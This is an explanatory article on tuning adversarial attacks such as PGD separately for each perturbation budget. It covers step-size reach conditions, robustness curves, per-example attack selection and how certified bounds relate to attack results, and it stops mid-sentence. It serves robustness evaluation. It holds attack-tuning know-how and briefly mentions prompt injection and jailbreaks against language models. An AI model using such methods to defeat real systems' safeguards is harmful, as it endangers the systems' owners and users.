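# Tuning adversarial attacks separately for each perturbation budget

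## Perturbation budgets, attacks and attack settings

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for such inputs. Researchers use attacks to measure robustness, which is how often a model stays correct when an attacker alters its inputs. Every test has a perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker may change an input, and every attack has settings, such as how far it moves at each step. Tuning an attack separately for each perturbation budget means choosing those settings again whenever the budget changes. An evaluator who skips this can overestimate robustness without noticing, because an attack that fails due to poor settings produces the same result as one that fails because the model is robust.

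### The threat model and ε

A robustness figure means little unless the tester specifies what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this specification the threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Knowledge ranges from full access to the model's weights (the white-box case) to seeing only its answers. The most important capability here is how much the attacker may change the input, usually written ε.

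A standard colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255. Under the maximum norm, ℓ∞, a budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attacker may change every number at once, and an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of them. Other norms measure the size of a change differently, so their ε values are not directly comparable. The ℓ2 norm takes the straight-line length of the whole change, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, and ℓ0 counts how many values changed.

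The choice of eight levels (8/255) is a convention, though there are limits on what budgets make sense. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, and no model can beat guessing. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as the usual CIFAR-10 choices and found no stated reasons for them. They also provide a reference point for judging a budget, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images with different labels. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images this distance is 0.27, almost nine times 8/255. For German traffic signs it is only 0.07, so the same budget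 is much more demanding there.

Carlini and colleagues admit that real attackers seldom keep their changes within a norm bound. They defend such limits by arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a given ε. Attack success rate measures how often the attack succeeds. For untargeted attacks, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, calculate it only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so robust accuracy and attack success rate need not add up to 100%. For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 87.3% on clean images to 45.8% under attack, the success rate is 41.5/87.3, or about 47.5%.

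Robust accuracy plotted against ε gives the robustness curve, which Göpfert and Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed as a replacement for measurements at single points. For each test image x, let δ*(x) be the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong. Then

ρ(ε) = (number of images with ‖δ*(x)‖ > ε) / (number of images).

An image that the model misclassifies without any perturbation has δ* = 0 and counts as an error at every ε. As ε grows, the true curve can only fall or stay level.

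Computing δ* for a large network is usually infeasible, so evaluators run an attack instead. A successful attack proves that a fooling perturbation exists, but one may still exist when the attack fails. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and a weaker attack raises it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about current benchmarks in *Adversarial Frontiers*. A high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

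The whole curve matters because the ranking of models can change with the budget. Risse and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 model that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images) with one trained on a provable bound on its worst-case loss. The adversarially trained model had higher robust accuracy at 1/255 (62% against 57%) but lower at 4/255 (32% against 43%) and 8/255 (8% against 27%). Yet they found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results at only one budget, and this practice has continued. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the reference value of a popular leaderboard, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2.

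In the 2020 comparison, Risse and colleagues ran their ℓ∞ attack with a software library's default settings, so some of the gap between the models may be due to the attack.

### From one step to many

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would make the model's error worse, and then moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

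x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)),

where y is the correct label and L the loss. The reasoning comes from linear models. If a model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds them up, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by ε·m·n. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255 that is about 96 times the average weight, from changes that are each tiny.

On logistic regression FGSM is exact. A deep network bends, and a direction that was harmful at the original image may be useless eight levels away. Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient again after each:

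x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y))).

Here x is the current version of the image and α is the step size. The projection Π pulls the result back into the permitted region. For ℓ∞, it clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a value that starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale and gets a positive sign at every step goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and stays there. FGSM is the special case of one step from the original image with α = ε.

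PGD has four settings that an evaluator must choose.

- **Step size, α.** Large steps cross the region quickly but may jump over a good perturbation. Small ones may run out before they get anywhere.
- **Number of steps.** More steps give the attack more chances to correct its course.
- **Restarts.** PGD usually begins at a random point inside the region, and a second run from another point may succeed where one run failed.
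- **Loss function.** The default is cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that when a model is almost certain of the right label, the gradient of this loss can round to exactly zero, and then the attack stands still.

Carlini and colleagues warn that an attack's settings can change its success rate by an order of magnitude. They add that most settings can be safely moved in one direction, and that using more steps, for example, is typically better. Step size can't be set this way, which is a good part of why it needs tuning.

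The gap between single-step and multi-step attacks also varies with ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that at small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, but at larger ε it is not.

### The other budget

In this literature, "budget" can also mean the compute budget, which is the number of gradient steps, model evaluations or hours the attacker or evaluator may use for the search. Croce and Hein, for instance, use "budget" for the number of iterations. Scionis and colleagues count forward and backward passes through the model, so 500 gradient steps count as 1,000 queries.

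With the model and ε fixed, a more thorough search for adversarial examples can lower measured accuracy. On their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps of 2/255, and 45.8% with twenty such steps. Restarts have a similar effect. On their model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3, forty-step PGD left 93.2% of images correctly classified when run from one starting point and 90.4% when the best result from twenty was used.

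A robustness claim should specify the perturbation budget, but in white-box tests it mostly shouldn't depend on the attacker's compute budget. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Black-box attacks are different because a model's owner may limit how many queries an outsider can make. Dong and colleagues separate the two budgets by plotting accuracy against ε in one curve and against the number of iterations or queries in another.

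### Choosing the settings

To measure a robustness curve with fixed settings, an evaluator picks one candidate from a list of settings, usually by trying the list at a single reference budget, and uses it at every ε. With per-budget settings, the evaluator tries the list again at each ε and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest robust accuracy there. The measured attack is then at least as strong as the fixed choice at every ε, provided the fixed choice stays on the list.

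Per-example selection counts an input as broken if any candidate breaks it. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly. Setting A breaks 40 of them, and setting B breaks 35, including 10 that A also breaks. Per-budget selection picks A, which gives 60% robust accuracy. Per-example selection counts all 65 broken images, which gives 35%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-example count, but note that the best single attack often comes very close to it. Croce and Hein's results support both points, although they applied the count to four different attacks rather than four settings of one attack. On a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, the strongest attack alone gave 44.28% and the per-example count gave 44.04%. On a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, whose activation function makes gradients nearly useless, the figures were 20.44% and 18.50%.

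### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Per-budget settings are sometimes called adaptive settings, which can be confused with the much better-known term "adaptive attack". *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an adaptive attack as one "specifically designed to target a given defense". Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all of them had come with an adaptive evaluation.

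One of the thirteen defences replaced the usual training loss with a rule that assigns each image to the nearest of several fixed points. Its designers had attacked it with ordinary cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues adapted the attack to this rule by minimising the distance to a wrong class's point, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031. The gain came from understanding the defence and didn't require a separate step size at each ε. Someone could use the same adaptive attack to plot a whole curve with the step size α fixed throughout.

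Poor settings can also spoil an evaluation when the attack itself needs no redesign. Another of the thirteen defences trained a group of models to disagree with one another, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no reason why standard gradient attacks should fail on it. They suspected the attack settings, which were ten steps of ε/10. These steps add up to a distance of ε, which is enough to get from the centre of the allowed region to its edge if every step goes in the same direction, but only half the distance from one side to the other.

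### Eight budgets, one step size

Suppose an evaluator tunes PGD at 8/255, chooses ten steps of 2/255 starting from the original image, and uses these settings for a curve over eight budgets.

| ε | Step size as a share of ε | Steps from centre to edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 200% | 1 |
| 2/255 | 100% | 1 |
| 4/255 | 50% | 2 |
| 8/255 | 25% | 4 |
| 12/255 | 17% | 6 |
| 16/255 | 12.5% | 8 |
| 24/255 | 8% | 12 |
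| 32/255 | 6% | 16 |

Ten steps of 2/255 can move a value by at most 20/255. At budgets of 24/255 and 32/255, the attack therefore never reaches the edge of the allowed region, the projection has no effect, and both runs produce exactly the same images at every step. The curve is flat between these two budgets because the attack cannot use the extra room, but a reader could easily mistake this for robustness to large perturbations.

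At 1/255 the step is instead too large. It is as long as the region is wide, so every value lands on one limit or the other and the attack can only jump between corners of the region. This may do no harm where the loss is nearly linear, because the worst perturbation is then at a corner, but elsewhere the attack cannot settle on a perturbation between the corners.

Standard checks would catch the flat tail. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to confirm that success rises with ε and to extend the curve until the attack always succeeds. These checks would probably miss a loss of strength at small budgets, where the curve still slopes downwards but sits too high. Dong and colleagues avoided the crudest form of the problem by scaling the step size with the budget. Most of their white-box tests used α = 0.15·ε and 20 steps, which is enough to cross the region at any ε. However, 0.15 may not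 be the right fraction at every budget, and they left the effect of attack parameters to later work.

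## Why retuning at each budget gives a stronger attack

The case for retuning an attack at each ε follows from a simple comparison of maxima and requires no facts about neural networks. The same comparison shows why tuning an attack can never prove that a model is robust.

### The chain of inequalities

Suppose an evaluator has n test inputs and a list of candidate settings. Let bᵢ(ε, h) be 1 if the attack with settings h makes the model wrong on input i within budget ε, and 0 if it fails. The success rate of h at that budget is the average over the inputs:

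S(ε, h) = (1/n) · Σᵢ bᵢ(ε, h).

The average covers all n inputs, and an input that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as a success for every setting. Success rate and robust accuracy therefore add up to 100%. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) uses this convention, but Dong and colleagues count successes differently.

Let h₀ be the setting that an evaluator with fixed settings uses at every budget. Let W(ε) be the true worst case, the share of inputs for which some perturbation within ε makes the model wrong, whether or not anyone has found it. Let C(ε) be the certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out any such perturbation. Then, at every ε,

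S(ε, h₀) ≤ maxₕ S(ε, h) ≤ (1/n) · Σᵢ maxₕ bᵢ(ε, h) ≤ W(ε) ≤ 1 − C(ε).

In words: fixed settings ≤ per-budget settings ≤ per-example selection ≤ the true worst case ≤ 1 − certified accuracy.

Retuning at each budget does at least as well as using the fixed setting h₀ throughout, because h₀ is one of the candidates and the best candidate is chosen at each budget. The two approaches do equally well at a given budget when no other candidate beats h₀ there. Retuning therefore gains nothing if h₀ is best at every budget, but if no setting is best at every budget, any fixed choice does worse than retuning at one or more of them.

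Per-example selection, which chooses the best candidate setting for each input, gives an attack at least as strong as using one setting for each budget. At any budget ε, it succeeds on every input where the per-budget setting succeeds. Its success rate is therefore higher unless the per-budget setting also succeeds on every input where any other candidate does.

The true worst-case success rate, W(ε), is at least as high as the rate these attacks achieve, because each success comes with an actual perturbation inside the budget. No input can be both breakable and certified, so W(ε) and C(ε) add up to at most 100%. They add up to exactly 100% when the proof method determines whether each input is breakable.

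The derivation assumes each success rate is known exactly, although the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. It also doesn't compare attacks that use the same amount of compute. Trying three candidates takes about three times as many gradient steps as running one, and an evaluator could use the same compute for three random restarts of h₀. The derivation guarantees that adding candidates never weakens the attack, but it doesn't show whether three candidates would break more inputs than three restarts.

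### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tries three settings at three budgets and gets the following success rates. The numbers are invented.

| Setting | Small budget | Middle budget | Large budget | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 35% | 45% | 33.3% |
| B | 15% | 40% | 60% | 38.3% |
| C | 8% | 30% | 70% | 36.0% |
| Best at each budget | 20% | 40% | 70% | 43.3% |

B is the best fixed choice on average. Choosing separately at each budget means using A at the small budget, B at the middle one, and C at the large one, which raises the average by 5 points. The gain is 5 points at the small budget and 10 at the large one. There is no gain at the middle budget because B is already the best choice there.

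An evaluator who tunes only at the large budget picks C, which misses 12 of the 20 points available at the small budget and 10 of the 40 at the middle one. An evaluator who tunes only at the small budget picks A, which misses 25 points at the large one.

C gives robust accuracies of 92%, 70% and 30% as ε grows, while per-budget settings give 80%, 60% and 30%. C's curve falls steadily, so it passes the check from Carlini and colleagues that attack success should rise with the budget. Yet using C could reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model has 86% robust accuracy at the small budget under well-chosen settings. The first model looks 6 points better than the second when the evaluator attacks it with C, but 6 points worse with A.

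The table doesn't contain enough information to calculate the success rate under per-example selection. At the middle budget, the three settings break 35%, 40% and 30% of the inputs. If B breaks everything that A and C break, the per-example rate is 40%. The three rates add up to 105%, so if the sets overlap as little as possible, they cover every input and the per-example rate is 100%. An evaluator who wants the true figure has to record which inputs each setting broke.

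### Choosing settings for each input

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, named per-example selection "attack bundling" and added it to CleverHans, a software library of attacks. In his extreme example of what a single attack can miss, each of n attacks breaks exactly one of n inputs, and no two break the same one. The best single attack has a success rate of 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, but an attacker who picks an attack for each input breaks all of them.

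Real settings overlap far more than this. On an MNIST model at ε = 0.3, Goodfellow bundled two configurations of PGD with random noise. One took 40 steps of 0.1 and the other 1,000 steps of 0.04. The bundle was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone, though bundling several restarts of each attack made it stronger still.

Per-example selection assumes an attacker who can try many attacks on one input before choosing one. White-box attackers can usually do this on their own copy of the model. Goodfellow lists cases where it is less realistic. An online service may ban an account that seems to be testing attacks, and an attacker who sees the input only at the last moment may run out of time. If the model's answers are partly random, a perturbation that worked once may fail when reused, so he suggests choosing the perturbation that works best on average over several calls.

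Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, also choose settings for each image, but without setting a budget first. Their "best effort mode" runs the attack on an image with different settings and keeps the successful result that changes the image least:

h*ᵢ = the h that minimises dᵢ(h), among the settings that fool the model on image i.

Here dᵢ(h) is the distortion, measured as the root mean square change in pixel values on the 0–255 scale. Changing every value by two levels gives a distortion of 2.

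Keeping the smallest successful distortion for each image produces the whole robustness curve at once. Suppose three settings fool the model on an image with distortions of 1.8, 0.9 and 1.4. The evaluator keeps 0.9, and the image counts as broken at every budget from 0.9 upwards. The success rate at any budget D is the share of images whose kept distortion is at most D. Because the curve draws on every setting tried, it amounts to per-example selection at every budget, and the success rate can't fall as D grows.

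Even at a single budget, one setting may not suit all images. BP, for example, is an attack that first looks for any adversarial image and then shrinks the change. Maho and colleagues judged its default step parameter, 0.03, too large for images close to a boundary between classes and too small for images further away.

Searching over settings for every image takes a lot of computation, and Maho and colleagues considered it infeasible for a whole collection of attacks. In their benchmark, they instead use BP with a step parameter calculated from each image's loss and gradient. They measure robustness by the half-distortion, the distortion at which accuracy falls to half its clean value. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, two standard versions of ResNet-50 had white-box half-distortions of 0.10 and 0.15, compared with 2.56 for an adversarially trained version.

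They also compared BP with PGD and a third attack, CW, in best effort mode on another network, EfficientNet. With a large compute budget, all three reached the same half-distortion, although BP reached it faster. On that network at least, the choice of attack mattered little once each had good settings and enough steps.

A recent thesis on language models gives formal names to two links in the chain. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines vulnerability as the share of inputs on which an attack produces an undesirable output. The "worst-case fixed attack" is the single attack with the highest success rate over all inputs:

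V_worst = maxₐ (average over inputs of the success of attack a).

The "pointwise-optimal" attack may differ from input to input:

V_opt-adapt = average over inputs of (maxₐ success of attack a).

Maloyan shows that V_opt-adapt is at least as large as V_worst when its list of attacks includes all those available to V_worst. If an evaluator applies the definitions separately at each ε, V_opt-adapt matches per-example selection and V_worst matches per-budget settings. In these definitions, a "fixed" attack is the same for every input, whereas fixed settings in a robustness curve are the same at every budget. The "adapt" in V_opt-adapt refers to choosing an attack for each input, which doesn't require redesigning the attack around a particular defence.

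The thesis also defines an average vulnerability, for an attacker who picks attacks at random. At the middle budget of the worked example, an attacker who chose A, B and C equally often would succeed 35% of the time. V_worst would be 40%, and V_opt-adapt would be between 40% and 100%.

### What an "upper bound of attack strength" is

An evaluator who tunes at every budget may say that the aim is to find the upper bound of attack strength, W(ε), which is the success rate of the best possible attacker within the budget. Tuning approaches this bound from below. If a tuned attack succeeds 40% of the time, the best attacker succeeds at least 40% of the time, and a better search may later find an attack that succeeds 55% of the time.

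The same measurement is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attack breaks 40% of inputs, robust accuracy is at most 60%. Papers state this bound in terms of different quantities, which makes them look inconsistent. Carlini and colleagues write that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while Goodfellow calls the bundled error rate a lower bound on the worst-case error. Scionis and colleagues use the distance an attack finds, which is never smaller than the true minimum. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the model's loss, which attacks bound from below and certification methods bound from above.

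| Quantity | A successful attack gives | A proof gives |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the best attacker | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| Robust accuracy | Upper bound | Lower bound |
| Size of the smallest fooling perturbation | Upper bound | Lower bound |
| Worst-case loss | Lower bound | Upper bound |

Better tuning tightens the bounds in the middle column and leaves the right-hand column unchanged. Even if an attack were perfectly tuned, its results would not prove that no stronger attack exists, so an upper limit on what the attacker can do has to come from certification.

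### How certification limits the attacker

A verifier is a program that certifies an input by showing that no allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method based on the margin, which is a wrong class's score minus the right class's score. For each wrong class, the verifier checks whether the largest margin that any allowed perturbation can produce is negative. If it is negative for every wrong class, the model classifies the input correctly under all allowed perturbations.

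Finding that largest margin exactly usually takes too much computation. Many verifiers therefore search a larger, simpler set that contains every output the network can produce. The margin they find is never smaller than the true one, so a negative result certifies the input. A positive result may mean either that the model is vulnerable or that the approximation is too loose. For one image of a handwritten 8, a loose verifier gave a bound of +0.036 for the class "2" and could not certify the image. A tighter verifier gave −0.179 for the same class and certified it.

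After an attack and a verifier have both run, each input is broken, certified or undecided. The undecided share equals the gap between the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy, and it is the most that better attack settings could still add to the success rate.

Maleki and colleagues measured both bounds on two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1.

| Network and verifier | PGD success rate | Certified accuracy | True robust accuracy | Undecided |
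|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, tight verifier | 10% | 88% | 88–90% | 2% |
| First network, loose verifier | 10% | 42% | 42–90% | 48% |
| Second network, tight verifier | 12% | 88% | 88% | 0% |

On the second network the bounds are equal, so no choice of settings could improve on this PGD attack at this budget. On the first, retuning could improve the attack by at most 2 points. With only the loose verifier, an evaluator would have seen a 48-point gap between the bounds for the same attack and might have suspected poor tuning.

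A narrow gap therefore shows that both methods are close to the truth. A wide gap could come from either method or both, so the evaluator can retune the attack to see whether its success rate rises, or try a tighter verifier. Verifiers combine in the same way as attack settings under per-example selection, so an input counts as certified if any verifier certifies it. In another example from Maleki and colleagues, a verifier that needs little compute certified 14% of inputs, one that needs more certified 22%, and the two together certified 36%. The upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%, which left 12% of inputs undecided.

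Tight verification is slow even on networks this small. For the first network in the table, the tight verifier took about 329 minutes per image. Maleki and colleagues cut this to 111 minutes by running the loose verifier first and simplifying the slow calculation for the remaining images.

Some of the looseness can come purely from how the bounds are calculated. Interval bound propagation, a fast certification method, carries a range for each number in a network from one operation to the next. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a system that rotates and shrinks a two-number state at every step. For inputs within ε of zero, the true state never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero, but the calculated ranges reach about 93ε in each direction after 20 steps and keep growing. They grow because the method encloses each rotated box in a larger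 upright one and then repeats the process on the larger box.

The gap can also change with the budget. Using a combination of verifiers on the first MNIST network, Maleki and colleagues certified 88% of inputs at ε = 0.1, 68% at 0.2 and 36% at 0.25. Part of such a fall is a real loss of robustness, since larger perturbations break more inputs, but Maleki and colleagues note that loose approximations also fail more often as the budget grows. If the gap widens along a robustness curve, the cause may be attack settings that suit only small budgets, a verifier that has become looser, or both.

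For many models, certification can't help check the attack. Melis and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks often do better under attack than networks trained for certification, but are generally hard to verify. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that the best defences without proofs often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude better than anything researchers could certify. They also noted that a proof covers only the inputs the verifier examined, so even perfect certified accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee robustness on a new image.

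### When the two bounds are not comparable

The gap has the meaning described above only if both figures use the same inputs, norm and way of counting. Suppose a model classifies 80% of inputs correctly, an attack breaks a quarter of those, and a verifier certifies 58% of all inputs. Robust accuracy under attack is then 60%, so 2% of inputs are undecided. An evaluator who counts only the inputs the model first got right would report 75% robustness and a gap of 17 points.

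*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares robustness measured under attack with certified accuracy. The system it tests uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes a vote, and derives a certified radius from the votes. Measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 points. The paper attributes this gap to a cautious statistical bound based on only 200 noisy copies. But the attack figures cover only inputs that the model first classified correctly, while the certified figures cover all inputs and count abstentions as failures. The attack budget is also measured in the ℓ∞ norm and the certified radius in ℓ2. The paper acknowledges both differences and presents the comparison as a consistency check.

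A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each one by ε gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of √3072 · ε, or about 55ε. An ℓ2 certificate with radius ε therefore covers only a small part of the perturbations allowed to an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε.

Well-tuned attacks are also useful for testing verifiers, because they sometimes break an input that a verifier has certified. A valid counterexample inside a certified radius contradicts the guarantee (*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, 2026). The evaluator should first check that the perturbation is within the budget and that both methods use the same norm. If so, the proof or its implementation contains an error, or the guarantee covers a slightly different model from the one under attack. For example, Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to a network with exact arithmetic, not to a deployed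 version that rounds its numbers to 32 bits.

Some attacks have no proven upper limit to compare against. For attacks that stay within ε of the original input, Maloyan proves that vulnerability is at most the share of inputs for which the model's decision changes somewhere within that distance, assuming that the model gives no undesirable outputs without an attack. Prompt injections, which plant instructions in the text a language model reads, and jailbreaks, which try to get around its safety rules, don't stay within a small distance of the original. For these attacks Maloyan uses a curve fitted to data, which doesn't guarantee a limit. With only a list of attacks, an evaluator can still compare a fixed attack with the best on the list, or choose the best for each input, but can't tell how much stronger the best possible attack might be.

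## How the best settings change with the budget

Retuning at each budget helps only if the best setting changes as the budget grows. PGD's step size has to change for a geometric reason. In T steps of size α from the original input, no value can move further than αT. The attack can therefore use its whole ℓ∞ budget only if

αT ≥ ε.

An evaluator who keeps α and T fixed while raising ε will eventually break this reach condition.

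### How far the steps can go

Suppose an evaluator runs ten steps of 0.01 at nine budgets from 0.033 to 0.30. The steps add up to 0.10.

| ε | Step size as a share of ε | Furthest a value can move | Usable share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 30% | 0.033 | 100% |
| 0.067 | 15% | 0.067 | 100% |
| 0.100 | 10% | 0.100 | 100% |
| 0.133 | 7.5% | 0.100 | 75% |
| 0.167 | 6% | 0.100 | 60% |
| 0.200 | 5% | 0.100 | 50% |
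| 0.233 | 4.3% | 0.100 | 43% |
| 0.267 | 3.8% | 0.100 | 38% |
| 0.300 | 3.3% | 0.100 | 33% |

The attack produces the same perturbed inputs at all seven budgets from 0.10 upwards. The curve therefore has a false plateau, like the earlier curve with steps of 2/255, but this plateau covers most of the range, and the budget triples from its start to its end.

With PGD's usual random start, a value may begin at −ε and have to travel 2ε to reach +ε, so T steps of size α must satisfy αT ≥ 2ε. The effect of a shorter path can be calculated for a linear model, where the gradient never changes sign. Let r = αT/ε. Starting from the original input, each value moves rε in the harmful direction, or ε if r is above 1. Starting from a uniformly random point, each value ends up an average of (r − r²/4)ε from the original in that direction, for r up to 2. At r = 1, the random start therefore uses 75% of the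 budget on average, while starting from the original input uses all of it. Ten steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.30 give r = 1/3, and the random start then uses an average of 31%.

A random start can also hide the plateau. The starting noise grows with ε and may cause a few more misclassifications by itself, so the accuracy curve can keep falling slowly where it would otherwise be flat.

It is easy to reuse one step size for every budget by mistake. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a library of attacks for PyTorch, lists the budget, step size and number of steps as separate arguments, so a loop that changes only the budget keeps the same step size.

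Steps can also be too large, as the 2/255 steps were at ε = 1/255. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a single step near a corner of the region may leave it. The projection then pulls the point back to a face. If the attack starts from the original input, each value can take nine positions between −ε and +ε with α = ε/4, but only three with α = ε.

### When ten steps did worse than one

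Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) encountered the reach problem on tabular security data in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. In their earlier work, ten-step PGD had been a weaker attack than one-step FGSM, which reviewers found odd because PGD is a refinement of FGSM. To investigate, Rajhans and Khawarev ran PGD with five step sizes.

One of their models was a small neural network that labels network traffic records from the UNSW-NB15 dataset as normal or malicious. They rescaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.30 lets each feature change by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Their Robustness Index is the model's average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, and a lower index means a stronger attack. They used the same nine non-zero budgets as the table above.

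| Attack | Total step length | Budgets within reach, out of nine | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 9 | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.674 |

The two middle columns follow from the reach condition, assuming that PGD starts from the original record. PGD beats FGSM at the two step sizes that reach every budget and loses to it at the others. The largest of the five steps does best on average, even though it is three times ε at the smallest budget. In this test, steps that were too small weakened PGD far more than steps that were too large.

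Rajhans and Khawarev also blame the small steps, but their explanation contains arithmetic errors that reverse the mechanism. They write that ten steps of 0.01 add up to the full budget at ε = 0.30, but the steps add up to 0.10, a third of that budget. They also describe 0.01 as the largest budget divided by the number of steps, which is 0.03. Finally, they call 0.01 the weakest setting tested, although 0.005 was weaker.

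These errors lead them to place the problem at small budgets rather than larger ones. Clipping a value at the limit puts it on the boundary, but they think clipping keeps PGD away from the boundary at small budgets. With α = 0.01, the attack has full reach up to ε = 0.10 but not at the six larger budgets. The Robustness Index can't show this difference between budgets because it averages over the whole curve.

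The reach condition is the same for any kind of data, although they also describe the effect as specific to rescaled tabular data. A step of 0.01 is more likely to be large enough in image research because the budgets are often small. At ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), ten such steps cover more than three times the budget. On MNIST, where ε was 0.3, Mądry and colleagues also used steps of 0.01 but took 40 of them, for a total of 0.40.

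The ablation was run only once, with a fixed random seed, so the difference between 0.679 and 0.674 may mean little. The gap between 0.776 and 0.674 is much larger and follows the order that the reach condition predicts.

### Rules for scaling the step

Rajhans and Khawarev recommend setting α = ε/T at each budget. Starting from the original input, an attack with this step size can just reach the edge of the budget if every step goes in the same direction. On a linear model, the attack therefore ends exactly where FGSM does. An input value that takes even one step in the wrong direction can no longer reach the edge on the other side. Their ablation doesn't include this rule, and the two step sizes that beat FGSM were both larger than ε/10 at every budget.

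*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used a step size of 2ε/T with T = 40 steps, for budgets ε from 0.1 to 1.0. The steps add up to 2ε, exactly the width of the allowed region, so a value can reach either edge from any starting point.

The widely used step size of 2.5ε/T comes from a later version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues. Their main tests used one step size at one budget per dataset, but they also plotted accuracy over a range of budgets, using 100 steps of 2.5ε/100. They wanted the attack to reach the boundary from any starting point and still have room to move along it. The steps total 2.5ε, and crossing the region takes 2ε, which leaves 0.5ε for that movement.

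Other evaluators set the step size to a fraction of ε regardless of the number of steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) used 20 steps of 0.25ε and called this consistent with common protocols. Those steps total 5ε, compared with 3ε for the 20 steps of 0.15ε used by Dong and colleagues. A fixed fraction is safe only with enough steps. For example, an attack with a random start and a step size of ε/10 needs at least 20 steps.

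In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked image classifiers at many budgets while allowing changes to only some of the input values. They found that with some standard step sizes, the perturbations stayed well below the intended ε. They derived a rule for the step size from random walks.

Their ℓ2 rule starts from the sum of the steps. Let g₁, …, g_T be the step directions, each of length 1. Then the final perturbation is δ = α(g₁ + … + g_T), and its squared length is

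‖δ‖² = α² · (T + 2 · Σ gₛ·gₜ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different steps. If the directions are independent and average out to zero, the sum is zero on average and the expected squared length is α²T. Setting this equal to ε² gives α = ε/√T. If all the directions are identical, every product is 1, the squared length is α²T², and the same calculation gives α = ε/T. The two rules therefore correspond to a path that wanders aimlessly and one that never turns.

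Under ℓ∞, each value moves up or down by α at every step, so after T random steps it has typically moved about α√T. Godfrey and colleagues want the value that moved furthest to reach the edge. Among d values, the largest movement is about z·α√T, where z is the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/d. This gives

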